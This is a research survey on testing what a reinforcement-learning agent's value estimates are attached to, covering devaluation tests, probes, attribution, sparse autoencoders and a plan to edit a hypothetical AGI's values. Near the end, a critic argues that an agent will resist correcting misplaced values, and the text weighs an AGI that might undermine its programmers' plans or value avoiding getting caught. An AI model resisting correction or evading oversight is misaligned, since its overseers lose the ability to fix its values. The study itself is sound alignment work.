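The seriousness of this objection depends on the edit. A coin away from the wall is new but possible, so the critic's estimate shows how the critic would respond if the situation arose. No version of the game could show a blurred patch where the coin used to be. Training never shaped the network's output for such an image, so a change in the estimate may come from the blur and have nothing to do with coins.

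Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend editing the game's internal state and letting the game redraw the screen. They used this method to test a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The claim was that agents aim for tunnels in the wall of bricks. Sensitivity maps highlighted a tunnel, but when the team mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel. Of 46 claims the team found in papers using such maps, only three came with further experimental evidence.

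An edit to the game state can still change more than the researcher intended. For instance, moving the agent also changes its distance from everything else. One safeguard is to make the same edit in several ways. If removing a diamond lowers the estimate whether stone, sand or grass takes its place, the replacement probably isn't the cause.

### Wanted for itself, or as a means?

Even when an edit changes only the intended feature, a rise in the value estimate doesn't show whether that feature is rewarding or leads to something that is, because the estimate covers all the reward still to come. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) fitted a weighted sum of 19 features to the value estimates of agents that drive a taxi around a small grid. Having the passenger in the taxi got the largest weight, although the agent earns its reward for dropping the passenger off. Temporal-difference learning is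 supposed to produce this result, because it spreads value back to whatever comes before a reward.

A means to a goal can also have no effect on the value estimates. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so every position has a value of 0 and every square gets a share of 0. This includes a position where the agent will lose unless it blocks the opponent's row.

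Studying a learned reward function instead of a critic avoids only part of the problem. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ does not change which policy is best. If Φ is 1 while the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise, this adds about 1 to the reward for picking up a key and subtracts 1 when the key is used. Editing the situation would then show a reward for keys, even though the best policy treats them exactly as before.

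The distinction matters when an agent's understanding improves. The agent that disliked phlogiston for its own sake and the one that only wanted to keep animals from suffocating might have had identical value estimates until they learned about oxygen.

### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists separate means from ends in animals by spoiling the reward, as in the sign-tracking experiment with sugar solution, a method called outcome devaluation. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Rats that then learned to dislike the pellets pressed less in a test where no pellets came.

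The experimenter has to withhold the pellets, because otherwise a rat could learn that pressing now has an unpleasant result. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version with a built-in comparison. Animals learn one action for food pellets and another for sugar solution, and the experimenter then spoils only one of the rewards.

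An animal that keeps pressing may value pressing for its own sake, or it may be pressing out of habit. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats pressed as much as ever for pellets they had learned to avoid, but pressed less once the pellets began to arrive again. They disliked the pellets, but this had not affected their pressing until then. Another test is whether an animal will work to get the lever itself, as sign-trackers do.

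The devaluation also has to succeed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if an outcome keeps some of its value, actions aimed at it can look like habits. Changing an animal's needs may not be enough. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes rats that learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. When they were thirsty instead, they worked harder for it only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. This fits Byrnes's point about cocaine, that knowing about a reward doesn't create an attachment to it.

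The water test in Crafter resembles devaluation, because raising the agent's water level makes visible water less useful. At low health, visible water raised the value estimate more when the agent was thirsty than when it was fully watered in 98% of situations. But the agent had experienced many levels of thirst in training, so the critic could have learned water's value at each one. A devaluation test needs a change in the reward that the critic has never encountered together with the means of getting that reward.

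### A devaluation test for an agent

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a machine version of the outcome devaluation test for studying compulsive behavior. An experimenter sets the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase, then tests the agent without feedback. The experimenter also checks whether the agent has learned which response brings which outcome. Artificial agents have an advantage over rats because the experimenter can compare identical copies.

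A similar test could show whether a critic assigns value to keys themselves, apart from the chests they open. Suppose an agent with a world model lives in a maze where keys open chests and shovels dig up gems, and each chest or gem gives a reward of 1.

1. Add and remove a key in many situations, and record how much it changes the value estimate. Do the same with a shovel.
2. Make two identical copies of the agent. Place one in front of open chests, with no keys in sight, and pay it nothing. Give the other the same experience with the usual reward.
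3. Check that the first copy's estimate for an open chest has fallen to zero, and that its world model still predicts that keys open chests.
4. Let both copies update their values by planning with their world models. They should not replay old records, which still contain the old rewards.
5. Stop all learning, and repeat the measurements from the first step.

If a key added 0.7 before and adds nothing now, the key was valued only as a means to chests. If it still adds 0.2, that part of its value has some other source. The shovel's contribution should stay the same, as should the key's in the second copy.

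If the key still adds the full 0.7, the critic may value keys independently of chests, or its estimate for keys may not yet reflect the change in what chests are worth. The value estimate for standing a few steps from an open chest can help separate these explanations. If that estimate has fallen and the key's hasn't, the key probably has value of its own. If neither has fallen, the test has failed to separate them.

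Such failures are common. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test in which an agent learns to reach two goals with rewards of 4 and 2. The experimenter then cuts the larger reward to 1 and lets the agent experience only the area around that goal. An agent that makes good use of its world model should then head for the other goal from almost everywhere. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) found that two well-known agents with learned world models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, adapted poorly. A third, MuZero, had already done badly in the original test.

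Wan and colleagues also compared three much simpler agents that performed equally well before the change. Only one adapted, and it differed from one of the others only in updating the values of randomly chosen states instead of the state it was in. That other agent failed because it never recalculated the values of places it had stopped visiting, not because it was more attached to the first goal.

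A critic without a world model, like the one in CoinRun, has no planning step that could lower its estimate for keys when chests lose their value. Unless keys and chests happen to share features in the network, the estimate for a key can't change until the agent picks up keys again and finds that they no longer lead to reward. Until then, every value that such a critic has learned works as if the agent wanted the thing for its own sake. Further training with keys would also correct a critic that had overvalued them for themselves, so it can't show whether the critic valued keys that way or only as a means to chests.

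## What can be learned by looking inside the network?

Erasing a coin from the screen also removes something yellow and something round. Inside the network, the coin, its color and its shape may be separate patterns of activity. If so, researchers can change one pattern, leave the others alone, and see whether the value estimate changes. This test comes closer to the definition of attachment than any edit to the screen. Naderi and colleagues edited situations and found that a critic can use an agent's inventory to measure progress, but such edits can't show how the network encodes progress.

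Researchers first have to find the right pattern among thousands of unlabeled numbers. Much of their work has been on actors, so it often reveals more about what drives an agent's behavior than about its value estimates.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. For any position, its network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the game's outcome. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to test whether the network had learned concepts that human players would recognize.

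The team defined each concept as a function that computes a score from the board. Many of these functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose hand-written evaluation includes scores for king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They programmed another 116 for features such as forks and pins.

The network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers. A linear probe predicts the concept's score c from the numbers z₁, z₂, … in one layer:

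predicted c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training looks for weights that keep the errors small, with a penalty on large weights that pushes most of them to zero. For concepts with numerical scores, each probe learned from 100,000 positions. The team tested it on 30,000 others, using this measure:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average score)

A probe's r² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always guesses the average. After 64,000 of the network's million training steps, a probe on the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and it was more accurate in later layers.

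A probe can also score well by learning to compute the concept rather than reading it from the network. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which the probe is trained to predict something the network can't have learned. McGrath and colleagues had probes predict random numbers. They also trained probes on the raw board to see how much the network's processing helped. The board already contains all the information, so processing can only make it easier to read.

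Even with good controls, a probe shows only that a concept can be read from the network, not that the network uses it. Suppose the critic that puts all its weight on the wall also has a coin pattern in its network, perhaps because the actor uses one. A probe will detect coins even though value isn't attached to them.

A probe may also pick up something other than the concept it was trained on. The worst errors of a probe trained to predict Stockfish's evaluation from AlphaZero's network included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search handles them, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

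A low probe score doesn't prove that the network lacks a concept. Because of the penalty on weights, a probe for queen captures might ignore squares where the queen is seldom captured. A concept can also be readable in one layer but not in a later one. Probes for threats were most accurate in an early layer and much worse near the end, possibly because the network had already used the information.

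### Fitting the value estimate with named concepts

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output directly from concepts c₁, c₂, … computed from the board:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The team fitted the weights separately at many points in training. When the only concepts were differences in piece counts, the weights came close to the values in chess books after 128,000 steps. When the concepts were six broader Stockfish scores, material (roughly, the worth of a player's pieces) began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later.

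Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached a similar view by studying games between versions of the network before he saw these results. He judged that the 16,000-step version had only a crude understanding of material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. The weights therefore seem to reflect how the network actually plays.

The fitted weights don't show what caused the value estimate. Suppose a critic's estimate depends only on mobility. A player with more pieces usually has more mobility, so a fit that includes material but omits mobility will give material a large weight. If two concepts always occur together, as the coin and the wall do, the fit can't distinguish them any better than the critic could.

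### How value changes along a concept's direction

To test for a causal effect, we can split the critic into two parts. The first turns a situation into a pattern of activity a in some layer, and the second turns that activity into the value estimate F(a). If a concept corresponds to an arrow u of length 1 in that layer, the sensitivity of the value to the concept is

S = u · ∇F(a)

Here ∇F(a) is the gradient, a list of how fast the value estimate changes as each unit's activity increases, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. S is therefore the slope of the value estimate in the concept's direction. Unlike a probe's score, it is zero if the rest of the network does not use the concept.

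This concept gradient depends on having the right arrow, and a probe's weights can be the wrong one. Suppose a layer has two units:

- unit 1 = coin + wall
- unit 2 = wall

Suppose the critic's value is 10 times unit 2, so it depends only on walls. A probe for the coin has to subtract unit 2 from unit 1, so its direction is (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. The value's gradient is (0, 10), so its slope along the probe's direction is −7.1, which wrongly suggests that coins lower the value. When a coin actually appears, only unit 1 goes up, and the slope in that direction, (1, 0), is zero, which is correct.

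The probe's direction is good for reading the concept, but the network's activity moves in a different direction when the concept becomes active. A safer way to find this second direction is to compare the network's activity in situations that are identical except for the coin.

A gradient can also miss an attachment because it measures only the effect of tiny changes. If the value is 20 times the coin feature's activity but can't exceed 10, the slope is zero when the feature is fully active. Removing the feature would still lower the value from 10 to 0.

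### Attribution in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, used a method called integrated gradients, which deals with this last problem. It scales the layer's activity up from zero to its actual level and averages the slope along the way. Unit j's share of the value is

share of j = aⱼ × (average of ∂F/∂aⱼ as the activity goes from 0 to a)

The shares add up to F(a) − F(0). In the example above, the slope is 20 over the first half of the path from 0 to a and 0 over the second half. The coin's share is therefore the average, 10, which is exactly how much F would fall if the coin were removed.

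The team applied this to the critic of an agent that failed about one in 200 CoinRun levels. Coins are the only reward, so the critic's value estimate is in effect the agent's discounted chance of getting the coin. To make the shares readable, the researchers combined them into a few features and looked at the screens that activated each one most strongly. Several features matched objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Coins usually raised the value estimate, and hazards usually lowered it.

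The method also explained some of the critic's errors. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. It fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent looked like a buzzsaw.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. A difference of three percentage points could easily go undetected when the screens being compared also differ in other ways.

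Hilton and colleagues found that some features had the opposite effect from what they expected. They suggest that this happens when two things occur together, as coins and long walls do at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the critic can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. If this explanation is right, the critic would lower its value estimate for a wall that appeared without a coin. A negative share for walls would then be accurate, and a check on the critic's values should report it.

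Attribution relies on slopes measured while the network's activity is at partial strength. That activity may match no situation the agent could meet, so the slopes may be meaningless. Hilton and colleagues found the shares especially strange in unusual frames, such as the one with the false buzzsaw.

### Cutting a feature out of the network

Hilton and colleagues tested their interpretation by changing the network's weights. If v is the direction of a feature, the following operation removes the feature from the activity a and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged:

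a′ = a − v (v · a) / (v · v)

They built this operation into the next layer, once for buzzsaws and once for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed because of each hazard:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
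| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits were well targeted. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in the last column.) But removing the buzzsaw feature caused only about two fifths as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. If a critic's estimate hardly changes when researchers remove a coin feature, the critic may likewise have another way of detecting coins.

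The team could find features like these only in agents trained on many different levels. Two researchers judged features from agents trained on various numbers of levels, and on average found 20% interpretable with 100 levels and 84% with 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorize how much time was left in each level. The judging was subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess which kind of agent they were looking at. They suggest that features become interpretable when training varies the things they represent, but call this idea "highly unproven".

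If they are right, the network may be hardest to read when training varies too little, which is also when reward is most likely to become attached to the wrong concept.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes divided, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for the number of steps, so the agent seems more likely to pursue cheese that looks close.

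Halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. By looking at them, the team found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test whether these channels guided the agent, they replaced their activity with activity from another maze. This disrupts the network less than setting the activity to zero, because the network itself produces the new values.

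Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the dividing point in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location, but they also carry something else, since the swap sometimes changed the move even when the location was the same.

The researchers could redirect the agent as if they had moved the cheese, by raising a single number out of 32,768. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other parts that track the cheese, which the team didn't find.

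Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector controlled how strongly the agent pursued cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue it more. The result makes more sense if the vector represents the presence of cheese, since adding it then gives the network no new information. They report that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

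These edits therefore changed the agent's representation of what was in the maze, not the value it placed on what was there. This is the right kind of edit for measuring attachment, but the team observed the agent's moves rather than a value estimate.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Some concepts that matter for values are about the future and can't be seen on the screen. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent has no separate world model, but it has a memory and processes each position several times before it moves.

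The researchers proposed two concepts for every square of the board. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either concept can also have the value "never". Linear probes read both concepts from the agent's memory far more accurately than similar probes could predict them from the board. Each of the main probes used only the 32 numbers the memory holds for one square, so it had little capacity to compute the answer itself. When the team made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans the probes read became more accurate.

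To test whether the agent followed these plans, the team built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's arrow for "never" to squares on the short route and the arrow for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added random arrows of similar length. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route:

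| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe arrows | Agent's route, random arrows | Box's route, probe arrows | Box's route, random arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on what the probes read. The success of the random arrows shows why such controls are necessary, since without them a success rate of 30% might have looked like evidence of a plan.

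Researchers could use the same experiment to test a critic, by adding the arrow for "this box will reach a target" and seeing whether the value estimate rises. Bush and colleagues measured only behavior, and we can't tell from an agent's plan which part of it the agent values. An agent that plans to push a box onto a target might value the box being on the target, the level ending, or the pushing itself.

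### Value signals in language models

Some reinforcement-learning methods for language models use no critic, so no part of the system explicitly estimates value. Instead, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Anyone who wants to inspect a value estimate has to look for it in the model's own activity.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, did this for several models. Their reason for expecting to find something is that, for an idealized agent that keeps some randomness in its choices,

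log π(a | s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ

where π is the policy, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and τ sets the amount of randomness. A good policy must therefore contain information about value. But the formula involves only differences. Adding 5 to V and to every Q leaves the policy unchanged, so a model could choose well without representing V at all. Xu and colleagues present the argument as motivation, not proof.

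Researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate from a model's activity the chance that its answer would be correct. They trained the probe using temporal-difference errors, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The probe's accuracy hardly changed when they kept less than 1% of its inputs, which they call "value neurons".

Before the model began its answer, the neurons predicted success with an average AUC of 0.67. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for one model it predicted success on math problems better than the neurons did (0.77 against 0.71). Some of what the neurons encode may therefore just be how hard the question looks.

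Next, the team set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. One model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Setting random neurons to zero had little effect. When the team zeroed the value neurons in layer 2, accuracy on a set of school math problems fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy on factual recall rose by 3.6 points on one test and fell by 3.0 on another.

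The team calls this evidence preliminary. The neurons may just have unusually large activity, so that removing them disrupts everything that depends on them. The factual tests make this less likely, but they covered only one layer, which was not the one where accuracy fell to 1.2%. Reasoning also takes many more steps than recalling a fact, so a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error.

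Even if the interpretation is right, these neurons encode how likely the model is to succeed at a task, not how strongly it is driven to succeed. A doctor can give an accurate prognosis without caring about the outcome. Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict changes in the chance of success, and used it to choose the best of four candidate next paragraphs. This raised average accuracy on the math problems to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. An outside program can therefore use this information to get more correct answers, but the result doesn't show whether the model itself uses it to decide what to write.

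### Sparse autoencoders

With all of these methods except attribution, researchers must start with a concept in mind. Sparse autoencoders attempt to find concepts without being given a list. They rely on the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has units. For example, a layer with two units can represent three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart, and as long as only one concept is active at a time, its arrow identifies it.

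A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns a layer's activity h into a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from them. Training minimizes

(error in rebuilding h) + λ × (sum of the features' activities)

where λ determines how strongly the autoencoder favors using few features. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to the activity from which an agent chooses its actions. It adds a third term, which requires the features to predict those choices as well, so that they keep information relevant to behavior. The features have no names at first, so the paper compares them with labeled concepts. A feature's precision is the share of its active cases in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's cases in which at least one of the chosen features is active.

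Training an autoencoder to use few features can merge the concepts that a check on values needs to separate. Suppose a coin and a wall each produce an arrow of length 1, at right angles to each other, and always appear together. Two separate features, each with an activity of 1, add 2λ to the quantity that training minimizes. One combined feature pointing halfway between them needs an activity of only √2, so it adds about 1.41λ and reconstructs the network's activity equally well. The autoencoder will therefore tend to learn a single "end of level" feature. Finding that the critic's value estimate depends on this feature won't show whether the estimate depends on coins or walls.

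The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on its training run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a paper whose title includes the claim that autoencoders "trained on the same data learn different features". If one autoencoder finds a coin feature and another finds separate features for near and distant coins, both sets of features may describe the network equally well, but they imply different things about what the critic values.

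With so many features, some will also match a concept by chance. If 16,384 features are each active at random in half of all situations, and a researcher has labeled ten situations, about 16 of the features will match all ten labels. Labeling more situations and comparing with random features help to rule this out.

Labels based on what activates a feature may not describe what the feature does, because features can encode functions as well as concepts, as the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) indicates. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, a simple probe may be a better tool than a sparse autoencoder. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that simple probes generalize better to unfamiliar data.

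### Building the concepts in

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, designers can make an agent calculate value from a short list of them. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, did this for teams of cooperating agents. Each agent's network turns what it has observed into a small number of concept slots. A slot contains a probability p that its concept is present and two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", which it blends:

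slot = p × present + (1 − p) × absent

The agent estimates an action's value as a weighted sum of the slots, with weights that depend on the overall situation. In principle, a researcher can switch a slot from present to absent and see how the estimate changes.

This works only if a slot contains nothing but its concept. Sun and colleagues mention that networks of this kind can suffer from concept leakage, in which other information gets around the restriction. Their own design seems vulnerable to it, because the network computes both lists from everything the agent has observed, so two situations with the same p can produce different slots. Training also requires the slots to contain enough information to rebuild the agent's observation, which is more than a plain "present" or "absent" could hold. The slots are also unnamed, so someone still has to work out what each one represents.

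### Ersatz interpretability

Byrnes suggests a simpler addition for a brain-like AGI. Such a system would probably have several innate drives, such as curiosity and a drive to do what its supervisor wants. If the total reward is a weighted sum of rewards from separate drives,

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

then, for a given policy, the total value is the same weighted sum of separate values, because averages add up:

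V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Each drive can thus have its own Thought Assessor. If a plan seems worth 8, the programmers might see that curiosity accounts for 7 and the wish to help for only 1. They can see this without understanding the plan, even if it is many steps away from anything innately rewarding. The same method works for any actor-critic agent with a separate value estimate for each part of its reward. The breakdown is no longer exact if the system does something more complicated than adding the drives up, such as ignoring any curiosity above a limit. Byrnes thinks a more complicated combination may be safer.

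Byrnes would also add assessors that inform the programmers but have no effect on the agent's choices. There could be 30,000, one for every word in the dictionary, trained on videos that people have labeled. Byrnes thinks it's possible that even ten million would add only 1% to the computation required.

Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability", a poor substitute for real interpretability, which would let people look at any part of a learned system and understand what it does and why. The assessors only track properties that the programmers chose in advance, such as whether a thought involves eating. If an AGI forms a concept that has no word and comes to value it, none of the 30,000 assessors will represent it. At best, a few for related words will respond.

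The breakdown by drive doesn't identify concepts either. If a plan gets 7 from a drive that rewards honesty, the assessor will output 7 whether the AGI values being honest or avoiding getting caught. An assessor for the word "dishonest" has the same problem if its labels came from lies that people had discovered. Even if it learned to detect dishonesty, like a probe, it couldn't show whether the dishonesty affects how attractive the AGI finds the plan.

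## Can a check tell in advance that a concept will break?

Editing a situation or a network's activity shows what an agent's value estimate depends on now. To find out whether a value will survive better understanding, researchers would also have to improve the agent's understanding and see what happens to the value.

### A check in six steps

A full check could go like this:

1. Find the concepts that the value estimate depends on, by editing situations and the network's activity.
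2. For each concept, list its rivals, meaning the other concepts that went along with it in training.
3. Build situations that contain one rival without the other, and measure the value estimate in each.
4. Teach the agent facts that should make it revise one of the concepts. Give an identical copy an equally long lesson about something irrelevant.
5. Let both copies update their values, and repeat the measurements.
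6. Do all of this at several stages of training, and with agents that differ only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

The irrelevant lesson is a control, since any further training can shift an agent's values by changing how its network encodes concepts.

Comparing agents trained with different random seeds can show whether the training rewards determined which concept an agent values. If one agent values coins and another with the same training values walls, the rewards left the choice open, and the next agent could value either. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the agents could share a bias toward the same wrong concept.

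| Step | Tried | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the concepts | Tracing a game agent's value estimate to features such as coins | Finding every concept that a large agent's values depend on |
| List the rivals | An algorithm that proposed two rivals in CoinRun | A list that is certain to be complete |
| Separate them | Moving the coin, as Langosco and colleagues did | Reliable test cases for concepts such as honesty |
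| Teach new facts | Giving language models false beliefs | Teaching an agent to split or drop a concept it values |
| Measure again | Measuring changes in behavior | Measuring changes in a critic's estimates |
| Compare agents | Comparing stages of one training run | Repeating the whole check with many seeds |

No one appears to have carried out all six steps on a single agent.

### Human flourishing, or someone saying the words?

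Byrnes has outlined a plan for a brain-like AGI that would need a check of this kind. The plan starts from an observation about people. Suppose the person you admire most tells you that the moon is wonderful, and you come to love it. You might collect moon-themed trading cards, and you would be horrified if someone planned to blow the moon up. Only the concept of the moon has gained valence, but it affects every thought that contains it, because a thought's valence is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts.

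An AGI that had learned from human language would have a concept of human flourishing. Under Byrnes's plan, the programmers would find the activity that stands for this concept and edit the value function to give it a very high value. If they set all other values to zero, the AGI might not achieve much, because it would see no value in things like recharging its battery. Byrnes therefore suggests letting the old values fade while the AGI learns new ones for whatever helps people flourish. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future, but knows of no better one.

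The programmers could look for the right activity by showing the AGI videos and recording which neurons are active when someone says "human flourishing". Byrnes accepts that those neurons may instead represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video, and would study when they are active and what they connect to before editing anything. The AGI would also have to understand that videos aren't the real world, which might require some training with a robot body.

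Suppose the programmers have made the edit and now want to check the result. They show the AGI four kinds of scene and record its value estimates. These numbers are invented:

| | Someone says the words | Nobody says the words |
|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| People don't flourish | 0.7 | 0 |

The words add 0.7 whether or not people flourish, while flourishing adds only 0.2 either way (0.9 − 0.7 with the words, 0.2 − 0 without them). If the programmers had looked only at scenes with both, the estimate of 0.9 would have seemed to show a strong attachment to flourishing. Yet this AGI would prefer miserable people who recite the words (0.7) to flourishing people who never mention them (0.2).

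There are two possible explanations. The AGI may value the words themselves, or it may treat them as evidence that people are flourishing, even when the pictures suggest otherwise. (People often believe a friend who says "I'm fine" in the same way.) A lesson can separate these explanations. Suppose the AGI learns that the speakers are actors who read the same script whatever is happening around them. The numbers after the lesson are also invented:

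| Scene | Before the lesson | After, if the words were evidence | After, if the AGI values the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing and words | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Flourishing only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Words only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the lesson, an AGI that used the words only as evidence has to judge from the pictures instead, while one that values the words themselves keeps responding to them as before. But as in the devaluation test with keys and chests, a lack of change is weak evidence that the AGI values the words unless the programmers confirm that it learned the lesson and that its values now reflect its new beliefs.

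Another lesson could test the concept of flourishing itself. Suppose the flourishing people in the videos were always content and in charge of their own lives. The AGI then learns about a drug that keeps people content but makes them obey orders. One AGI might still give 0.2 to a scene of drugged people, while another gives it 0. A third might give 0 even to people who are content and free, because it has replaced "flourishing" with new concepts that started out neutral. All three could have produced the same four numbers before the lesson.

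The concept "someone says the words" would probably hold up better under lessons like this than "people flourish" would. It is a robust concept that the programmers didn't intend, as is the pressing of a reward button.

### What critics of the plan said

One critic argued that people can care only about what they can perceive, so someone who can't tell a real smile from a forced one will end up caring about the shape of people's mouths. The critic added that such mistakes tend to persist, because correcting them looks like a loss by the person's present values. If you love a paper circle on your ceiling because you think it is the moon, you may not want to hear that the real moon is a distant rock that you have little power to protect.

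Byrnes replied that people can value the real moon even when they can't see it, and that valuing the wrong thing is different from valuing the right thing and making mistakes about how to get it. The lesson about actors tests for a similar difference. But if the critic is right that an agent will protect its misplaced values, the check has to come early. Byrnes hopes for a period when the AGI already understands flourishing but can't yet undermine its programmers' plans.

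Another critic worried that an AI might associate happiness with pictures of happy people and fill the world with pictures. The critic proposed giving the AI a fixed ontology of objects in three-dimensional space, so that programmers could refer to people directly. The critic acknowledged that this AI probably wouldn't count human minds running on computers as people unless someone programmed it to.

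Byrnes has no solution if the AGI's concept of flourishing breaks as it learns more. The AGI would somehow decide what it cared about, and the programmers would have no control over that decision. The AGI might stop human society from ever changing, because a changed society would match its old concept less well.

### Finding the rivals automatically

In the flourishing example, somebody had already identified the words as a rival, but a list of rivals made by hand is bound to leave some out. *Conservative concept* illustrates this with an AI that learns what a burrito is from labeled examples. The AI has no reason to exclude poisoned burritos unless some of the examples are poisoned burritos labeled as wrong. An example containing botulinum toxin may not teach it to avoid ricin, and examples of both may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine.

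An algorithm might find rivals that people would miss. Armstrong, who introduced the term "model splintering", tried this with four colleagues in *CoinRun*. They call the general aim concept extrapolation, which means extending the concepts an agent learned in training safely to new situations. The experiment had five stages:

1. The agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end.
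2. It explored 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward there.
3. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
4. A person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the correct one.
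5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The team also trained a "prudent" agent that had no human help and maximized the average of the two candidates. The baseline in this table is a program that always moves or jumps to the right:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
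| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. The prudent agent's result suggests that pursuing both rival goals can be a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which is correct. Byrnes has similarly suggested that an AGI that wanted both to be honest and to avoid getting caught might be safe enough, though Byrnes still considers this risky.

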